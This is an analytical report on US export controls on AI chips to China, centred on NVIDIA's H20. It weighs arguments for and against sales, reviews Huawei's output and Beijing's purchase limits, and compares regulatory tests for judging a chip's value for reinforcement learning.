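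Heim granted that fewer users would make Huawei's software worse, but he considered switching from CUDA a one-time effort, which Google had already made when it moved to its own chips. Chinese companies were buying Ascends as a hedge anyway, because they could not predict American policy. Chinese chip manufacturing would keep improving without AI orders, since the most advanced production lines mainly make phone chips. Schneider questioned Huang's figures because NVIDIA's share can fall sharply without Huawei selling many more chips if controls shrink the total market.

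Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin, former White House officials who had signed the July letter, made the political objection in *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025). They argued that the Chinese government has spent decades replacing American suppliers with domestic ones, whereas customers in a free market may stay with a familiar supplier. The government had backed efforts to replace NVIDIA long before Washington restricted the company's exports.

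Leicht saw some value in delaying the development of closely matched Chinese chips and software. He also objected that every H20 that serves a Chinese customer frees a Huawei chip for export. Selling to China could therefore help Huawei compete abroad, which would undermine the administration's own goal of getting other countries to adopt American chips.

Switching away from CUDA would hold back Chinese developers, at least for now. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. This dependence gives Washington lasting influence only if Beijing allows the chip purchases to continue.

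### How much of the case depended on RL

Few of the main texts relied on RL, and none estimated what share of training an H20 could do.

| Text | Treatment of RL | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| IFP | One of several new uses of inference | Frontier capability and weak enforcement |
| Somala | A sentence on agents that learn through RL | Reasoning models, agents and automated research |
| ARI | Not mentioned | Inference in general, chip supply and military use |
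| RAND | Not mentioned | Total compute |
| Leicht | Concedes that it can bring large improvements | China's reaction to a broader policy |
| Ginn | Not mentioned | Dependence on American software |

Heim came closer to the RL argument on ChinaTalk, where he said H20s were well suited to generating text for training the next generation of models. Even there, he mainly asked for a limit on the number of chips sold.

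If RL turned out to need few rollouts, IFP and Somala would lose part of their case, but the arguments about total compute, military use and market share would hardly change. If H20s generated most of the rollouts for a leading Chinese model, Leicht's distinction between development and deployment would be hard to maintain, though his concern about provoking China would remain. Supporters of sales could accept the whole RL argument and still think that slowing Huawei justified the sales.

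### Chinese models since 2025

Heim's prediction that China would match American models in 2025 was close. In spring 2026, DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the same range, although it says the United States has five times as much compute. It also tentatively estimates that controls raise Chinese companies' compute costs by about 60%. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* says the overall lead has changed hands more than once since early 2025. It also finds that the United States has a large advantage in coding agents that is not shrinking, which it attributes partly to chip shortages that slow Chinese laboratories' experiments.

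NVIDIA drew a different conclusion from China's progress, writing in August 2025 that "H20 export controls didn't slow China" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*). It was endorsing a second article by Ginn, who argued that DeepSeek and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) had released new models despite the pause in H20 sales. But the pause had lasted only a few months, and Chinese companies still had the H20s they had bought earlier. Somala had expected controls to take one to two years to have their full effect. According to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia amplifies op-ed claiming H20 export ban failed to slow China*, Ginn also said these advances relied on hardware better than the H20. If so, they are evidence about controls on better chips and show little about the effect of withholding H20s.

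Heim expected the shortage to affect deployment more than flagship models, so strong Chinese models are consistent with his argument. Some evidence fits this. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that Zhipu had to cut daily new registrations for its coding product to 20% of their earlier level because demand had overwhelmed its servers. DeepSeek's service also slowed or failed repeatedly. Even so, China was running AI on a very large scale by September 2026. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that Huawei put the country's use at about 500 trillion tokens a day.

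The July letter predicted that China's next generation of frontier AI would be built on H20s if sales resumed. No leading Chinese developer has confirmed building a named model on H20s, and accounts conflict on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. But the prediction has not had a fair test, since NVIDIA sold very few H20s after Washington agreed to resume exports.

### Huawei's output

Forecasts of Huawei's production differed widely. American officials expected 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Somala cited plans for 400,000, three-quarters of them the older 910B. Ginn wrote in July 2025 that Huawei was expected to ship millions within a year. IFP thought stockpiled parts would limit Huawei to about a million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had enough capacity for millions of Ascend dies. This was not a forecast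 of sales, because a finished chip also needs HBM and packaging.

The available figures don't confirm Ginn's number. City News Service reported in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" built from 910Cs. Huawei's standard super-node holds 384 chips, so 1,000 would contain about 384,000. This count excludes the newer Ascend 950 and chips in ordinary servers, so total output could be much higher.

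Shortages are easier to establish. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported that Huawei had raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing a lack of components. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia. If each has the 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth that Huawei announced, they would match the bandwidth of the same number of H20s. Inc. Russia also reported that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train on NVIDIA chips and use domestic ones mainly for inference.

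IFP and Heim were right that Huawei would struggle to meet demand, but the company progressed faster than a forecast based only on stockpiled parts would suggest. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei moved the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters while admitting that supply could not keep up. Supporters of sales can attribute the faster schedule to American controls, but it is equally consistent with Heim's view that China would build its own chips whatever NVIDIA sold.

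There is some support for Leicht's concern about exports. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company had no plans for large-scale AI chip exports because domestic demand exceeded supply, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report. More NVIDIA chips in China would have eased that shortage and might have left Huawei with chips to sell abroad. Xu also said Ascend chips now outsell NVIDIA's in China, but this is Huawei's own estimate, and Beijing's import limits helped make this lead possible.

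### Beijing's limits on purchases

The argument that sales would keep China dependent assumed that Beijing would let its companies buy. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, but it also reports that Beijing decided to ban purchases of NVIDIA products in September 2025, soon after Washington approved the H20. Miller had suggested three possible reasons for Beijing's earlier hostility to the H20: fear of surveillance, a wish to help Huawei, and pressure on NVIDIA to lobby for better terms. Beijing later admitted only a small fraction of the H200s that Washington approved, although the H200 is a much better chip. This makes the wish to help domestic suppliers look more important, since Beijing would probably have admitted more H200s if it had only been holding out for a better chip.

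This supports Pottinger and Tobin's view of Chinese policy but weakens their warning about the effects of sales, since chips that never reach Chinese developers can't help them. Earlier sales are further evidence against lasting dependence. NVIDIA made more than a million H20s in 2024, probably most of them for China, and Huawei kept developing its alternatives.

Huang was still making the market-share case in April 2026, when he called conceding China "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). NVIDIA stopped licensed H200 shipments in November, within days of his departure. It has not explained why, so the halt doesn't show that the company now rejects his argument.

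### Retaliation and the missing test

The closest test of Leicht's warning about retaliation came in November 2026, when Washington restricted chip rentals abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes an unusually warm summit that same week, at which President Xi said the two countries should keep disagreements from escalating. This is some evidence that China would not respond drastically, though it covers only a few days. Beijing could easily retaliate by letting its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States expire later that month.

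The interruption of H20 sales leaves open whether such chips should be controlled. A fair test of the case for control would compare Chinese development with and without a large, steady supply of new H20s, while testing the case for sales would require several years of unrestricted purchases under stable US rules. Neither happened after April 2025, because first Washington and then Beijing restricted purchases. Chinese developers also used many other chips, and outsiders can't isolate the H20's contribution without records of which chips generated the rollouts for particular models.

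## How could export rules measure a chip's value for reinforcement learning?

The simplest way to cover inference-strong chips would be to limit memory bandwidth as well as TPP. Such a limit would have covered the H20, but bandwidth tracks a chip's value for RL only roughly. In the mixed-fleet studies, an H20 generated rollouts at 0.18 to 0.95 times the speed of an H800, a range that the chips' specifications don't account for. Rules about how buyers use their chips could in principle target RL more closely, but it would be hard to distinguish a cluster that generates rollouts from one that serves customers.

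### Five chips by three measures

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Bandwidth per unit of TPP (GB/s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 1.69 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 0.30 |
| B30A | 18,000 or more | 4,000 | 0.22 or less |
| RTX Pro 6000D | below 4,800 | 1,398 | above 0.29 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,700 | 3,200 | 0.25 |

Three of the rows are partly estimates. The B30A is a reduced Blackwell chip that NVIDIA proposed for China and President Trump declined to approve. McGuire says the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, which puts the B30A at about 4,000 GB/s. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the B30A would have half the computing power of NVIDIA's B300, or about 1,125 teraFLOPS at 16 bits. Its TPP could be nearer 30,000, because the B300 is more than four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, and a chip's TPP is its highest score at any bit length.

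The RTX Pro 6000D is a workstation card for China with GDDR, the memory used in graphics cards. Reuters gave the card's bandwidth in the same report. The TPP ceiling in the table is inferred from the export rules, since a card above it would need a licence. McGuire puts the 910C's TPP at 80% of the H200's, although DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100.

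The next table applies four possible tests to these chips. It includes Huawei's 910C for comparison, because Huawei doesn't need an American export licence to sell it in China.

| Test | Chips caught | Chips missed |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | H200, B30A, 910C | H20, RTX Pro 6000D |
| Memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s or more | H20, H200, B30A | RTX Pro 6000D, 910C |
| Packaged with controlled HBM | H20, H200, B30A, 910C | RTX Pro 6000D |
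| Bandwidth per unit of TPP of 1 or more | H20 | All the others |

The last test identifies inference-strong chips but would make a poor control. It would allow the H200, which has more memory bandwidth than the H20 and is far better at weight updates. NVIDIA could also have gotten the H20 past this test by raising its TPP above 4,000 and keeping the same memory, which would have brought its ratio below 1.

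### A limit on memory bandwidth

In April 2025, IFP proposed two ways to control inference chips. One was to add memory bandwidth as a control metric alongside TPP and performance density. IFP said the advantage of this option was that BIS could choose any threshold and update it easily.

The effect of a memory bandwidth limit depends heavily on its level. If BIS had set the limit at the H100's 3,350 GB/s in 2023, NVIDIA could have sold the H20 with slightly slower memory, and the chip would have lost at most about 16% of its decode speed. In a fleet made up only of H20s, each chip's value for decode-heavy RL would have fallen from 0.34 to 0.31 H800s.

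A limit of 1,400 GB/s would have reduced the H20's value more, to about 0.20 H800s in an all-H20 fleet and from 0.7 to about 0.25 in a mixed fleet where H800s compute the updates. Reuters reported that the April 2025 restrictions used this figure, though NVIDIA's filing did not mention it. The RTX Pro 6000D was 2 GB/s below it, so NVIDIA had apparently designed a chip to fall just under the limit again.

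Buyers could respond to a limit on each chip's memory bandwidth by ordering more chips that fall under it. Three RTX Pro 6000Ds have slightly more memory bandwidth than one H20. The slow connections between the cards make them awkward for a large model, but rollouts from a small model can run on separate cards. A bandwidth limit would therefore need a second test alongside it, just as the rules pair TPP with performance density.

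The definition of memory bandwidth also leaves a loophole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule for the H200 counts traffic between a chip and its DRAM, wherever the memory sits. But it excludes DRAM that the chip reaches over an interconnect if the exporter has already counted that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, which applicants must report but the rule doesn't cap. A designer could therefore lower the capped figure by moving some memory behind a fast interconnect.

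### A ban on chips packaged with controlled HBM

IFP's other option would restrict any AI chip designed or marketed for data centres if it comes permanently attached to HBM that BIS already controls as a separate product. That control applies above 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre. Each of the H20's six stacks supplies about 667 GB/s, so a stack would have to cover at least 333 square millimetres, roughly three times its real size, to fall outside the control. Under this option, the H20 would have needed a licence, and BIS would not have had to write a new threshold.

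IFP considered a ban on chips packaged with controlled HBM simpler than a bandwidth limit but less flexible. It is also cruder, because it would treat a chip with one stack of controlled HBM the same as a chip with eight. A licence exception covers some less advanced HBM (BIS, 2024), so BIS would have to specify whether the ban applies to chips with that memory.

The obvious way to avoid the rule is to use a different kind of memory. The RTX Pro 6000D is not covered because it uses GDDR, and it might also be exempt as a workstation card. Chips that keep their data in memory on the processor itself would not be covered either.

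### A limit on total compute

BIS could instead limit how much computing power a buyer or country accumulates. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did this for a middle tier of countries, which excluded China. As BIS explained, each country had an allocation measured in TPP, and approved companies had their own allocations that did not count against their host country's. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The remote-access rule issued that month also limits total TPP, setting a threshold of 12 million for Chinese companies' use of a foreign data centre.

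In 2025, capping China's stock of chips at its existing level would have blocked the $16 billion order for H20s, which IFP said would more than double the number of H20s in China. But it is hard to decide how much each chip should count toward such a cap. Twelve million TPP equals 758 H800s or 5,067 H20s. The table converts those H20s into H800s using the earlier estimates of their value.

| Use of the 5,067 H20s | Worth in H800s | Multiple of 758 H800s |
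|---|---:|---:|
| Pre-training | 560–760 | 0.7–1.0 |
| RL on H20s alone, mostly prefill | 810 | 1.1 |
| RL on H20s alone, mostly decode | 1,720 | 2.3 |
| Decode-heavy rollouts in a mixed fleet | 3,550 | 4.7 |

TPP is therefore a fair way to add up chips for pre-training and prefill-heavy RL, but it undercounts H20s by a factor of two to five when the work is mostly decode. Adding up memory bandwidth overcounts them. A cap equal to the bandwidth of 758 H200s would allow only 910 H20s, which on their own would do the decode-heavy RL work of about 310 H800s. A cap on the number of chips would be worse than either, because it would count an H20 and an H200 alike and encourage designers to put more into each package.

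Buyers can evade a cap by spreading their chips among subsidiaries, intermediaries or small sites, and rollouts are especially easy to split. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) report a working group's view that if a developer can split a job across ten clusters, the threshold may have to be ten times lower. A tenth of 12 million TPP is about 76 H200s, a limit low enough to affect universities and start-ups.

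The November rule adds linked data centres together and also counts access through intermediaries. If a data centre won't or can't identify its customers, the rule presumes the supplier knows that a licence is required, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

### A sliding scale tied to Chinese chips

Rhodium Group describes and criticises a sliding scale that measures how far an American chip exceeds what Chinese buyers can get at home. Under this scale, the export limit would rise as Chinese chips improve.

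A scale tied to Huawei's chips would have allowed the H20 and much better chips if it were based on TPP, since the 910C has more than five times the H20's TPP. A scale based on memory bandwidth would have blocked the H20, which has 25% more bandwidth than the 910C, until Huawei's 4 TB/s version of the Ascend 950 arrived. The January 2026 rule allowed H200 exports, which neither scale would have done, because the H200 exceeds the 910C on both measures.

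Advertised figures are also an unreliable benchmark. A limit set at the 910C's advertised TPP would be about 12,700, but one based on DeepSeek's finding that the chip delivers 60% of an H100's performance would be about 9,500. McGuire notes that the Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C, so a limit tied to Huawei's newest chip would have become stricter even as Huawei improved its chips' memory.

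A sliding scale would also have to account for quantity. Under the export regulations, as IFP quotes them, a foreign product counts as available only if buyers can get enough of it to make the American control ineffective. Without such a condition, Huawei could loosen the limit by making a few excellent chips.

Rhodium's main objection is that each advance by a Chinese chipmaker would force Washington to relax its controls, which would give Beijing a second reason to subsidise domestic chips. Chinese companies would keep hedging against a future crackdown, so Rhodium expects the arrangement to be unstable.

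### Telling rollouts from customer service

End-use rules restrict what a buyer does with a chip. The supercomputer rule depends on the size of the installation, and the January 2026 conditions for the H200 depend mainly on who uses the chips. Neither distinguishes rollouts from other text generation.

A rule that tried to measure a chip's value for reinforcement learning (RL) would face a technical problem, because a generator in RL does the same thing as a chatbot service. Both load a model's weights, receive prompts and return tokens. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *ROSE* that the teams running RL and serving customers often work on a shared inference engine.

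The ROSE system goes further and runs both jobs on the same chips at once. It keeps the customer model and the RL model in memory together and gives customers priority when requests surge. To see how much capacity was free, Gao and colleagues replayed a day of recorded requests on eight H800s. On average, the requests used 18.9% of the chips' compute and 14.3% of their memory. In tests with 16 to 64 customer-serving H800s, RL ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on systems limited to their own fixed set of chips, and customers' response times stayed within target. Much of the gain came from having more chips, which is the difficulty for regulators, because chips sold for customer service also provide spare rollout capacity.

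An inspector could look for signs of RL, such as many answers to the same prompt, frequent changes of weights, or heavy use through the night. But companies that aren't doing RL also generate several answers and keep the best one, test new versions of their models, and process documents overnight. The flow of new weights can also be small. ROSE, for example, sends only the changes, which took less than 20 seconds over a 20-gigabit connection.

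IFP suggested that NVIDIA might need on-site inspections and a full account of each customer's clusters to verify compliance with the supercomputer rule. If Beijing allowed inspections, they could establish how many chips a site contains, but they would reveal little about what those chips had previously generated.

Mixed fleets create another gap, because the January rule limits passing on the weights of models "trained on" the H200s. If a company uses its H200s only to generate rollouts and computes the updates on H800s, it could argue that it trained the model on the H800s. The rule's notes define its bandwidth terms but don't define training.

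BIS has already exempted one use. The November rule doesn't require a licence when a data centre provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", software that selects products or videos for users, and gives BIS specified information. Legal 500 lists the details of this exemption among the rule's open questions. A similar exemption for chatbots would be easy to abuse, because the same chips could generate rollouts.

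### Renting access instead of selling chips

If American companies had rented out the H20s, as Heim suggested, they would have known from billing how many chips each customer used and for how long. Tang and Tran's working group thought limits on overseas data centres were "quite doable", because the US government can attach conditions when it approves the chips for export.

A provider that rents out chips still can't tell what the work is for without monitoring software activity and comparing accounts, which Tang and Tran warn would expose lawful users' data. The group also discussed strict checks for Blackwell chips and easier access to older ones. If BIS sorted chips by arithmetic speed, an H20 would fall into the category with easier access even though it is useful for rollouts.

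Rental already matters a great deal to Chinese developers. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an IFP estimate that rental could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. IFP made the estimate before anyone could observe the effect of the new restrictions.

Tang and Tran expect tighter rental rules to push some demand towards buying or smuggling chips, and larger H200 sales to reduce demand for rentals. The first prediction is consistent with conditions in November 2026, when Downing reported that black-market prices for racks of B300s had surged to $2.8 million as NVIDIA restricted its overseas partners. But the report came a week before the BIS rule, and other shortages may also have raised the price.

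### Why a fixed measure goes out of date

Developers keep changing what RL requires of a chip. In ROSE's two agentic test tasks, prefill accounted for 77% and 86% of all tokens, which makes arithmetic speed more important. Smaller KV caches, like that of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, let each gigabyte per second of bandwidth support more rollouts. Shorter number formats have a similar effect, since reading a model's weights takes a quarter as much memory traffic in 4 bits as in 16. TPP adjusts for number length but a bandwidth limit doesn't, so the bandwidth limit becomes looser in practice as developers adopt shorter formats.

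Chipmakers are also designing separate chips for prefill and decode, the two phases of generation. In September 2025 NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX for prefill, with a claimed 30 petaFLOPS at 4 bits and 128 gigabytes of GDDR. That would give it a TPP of 120,000 if none of the speed depended on sparse matrices. Even a third of that is nearly twice the January TPP limit, so the limit would cover the chip, but a ban on packaged HBM would not, because the chip uses GDDR. Huawei's Ascend 950 also comes in one version for prefill and one for decode.

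Chips built around SRAM, a small and very fast memory on the processor itself, pose the opposite problem, because none of the tests in the second table counts SRAM. Groq, a start-up whose technology NVIDIA licensed in late 2025, advertised 80 TB/s of bandwidth for its first chip, twenty times the H20's. Each chip held only about 230 megabytes, so storing Qwen3-32B's weights at 16 bits would take nearly 280 chips. The chip had no HBM, and its SRAM traffic would not count towards the January rule's DRAM limit. The existing rules still cover it, because its 8-bit arithmetic gave it a TPP of about 6,000. But an SRAM chip with the H20's arithmetic speed and a similarly large die would pass every test in the table.

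Accounts differ on whether NVIDIA has planned to sell such chips in China. In March 2026, two sources told Reuters that the company was preparing a Groq chip for the Chinese market, and one said the chip was neither downgraded nor specific to China (The Indian Express' *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*). Huang called the report "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq inferencing* (2026).

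In August, Liu cited two employees who said small shipments of a chip tailored for China would begin by the end of the year (*Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*). NVIDIA replied that it had no sales of LPUs (its name for Groq-type chips) in China and no China-specific LPU on its roadmap (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip* (2026)). That denial doesn't rule out selling the standard version there later. The reports were not about the Rubin CPX.

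Specialised chips are a reason to set separate limits on arithmetic and bandwidth, with a licence required above either one. Under a combined score, a designer could offset a very high figure on one measure with a low figure on the other, and buyers could then pair chips strong in arithmetic with chips strong in bandwidth. The bandwidth limit would have to include SRAM, perhaps with an allowance for how little data it holds. The limit would also need regular review. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department said in BIS's announcement of the January rule that controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

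### What broader rules would cost

Lost sales are the most visible cost. The orders IFP wanted to stop in 2025 were worth $16 billion. Other buyers could use the manufacturing capacity for chips not yet in production, but a rule that changes after production has begun can leave the chipmaker with losses, such as NVIDIA's $4.5 billion charge in 2025. Frequent revisions keep a limit relevant but make such losses more likely, unless BIS announces them well in advance.

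Rules based on a chip's specifications would also restrict a lot of ordinary commercial use. If ten Chinese developers each devoted 20,000 H20s to RL, enough for a run the size of Beam's, they would use a fifth of the million already in China, leaving 800,000 available for chatbots, translation and similar services. Leicht worried that the same reasoning could lead Washington to restrict workstation chips used in manufacturing, then access to American models. A limit of 1,400 GB/s is already low enough to affect workstation chips.

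Tighter rules may also speed up the switch to Chinese chips. Tang and Tran argue that each additional layer of monitoring gives Beijing another reason to rely on computing power it controls, and so shortens the period in which American suppliers have influence. Beijing's own policies push in the same direction. Tang and Tran cite reports that it approved some chip imports only if buyers also bought domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio. Rhodium notes that Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred new H20 installations, before the United States had restricted the chip. Beijing also banned the RTX Pro 6000D, which NVIDIA had designed to meet American limits.
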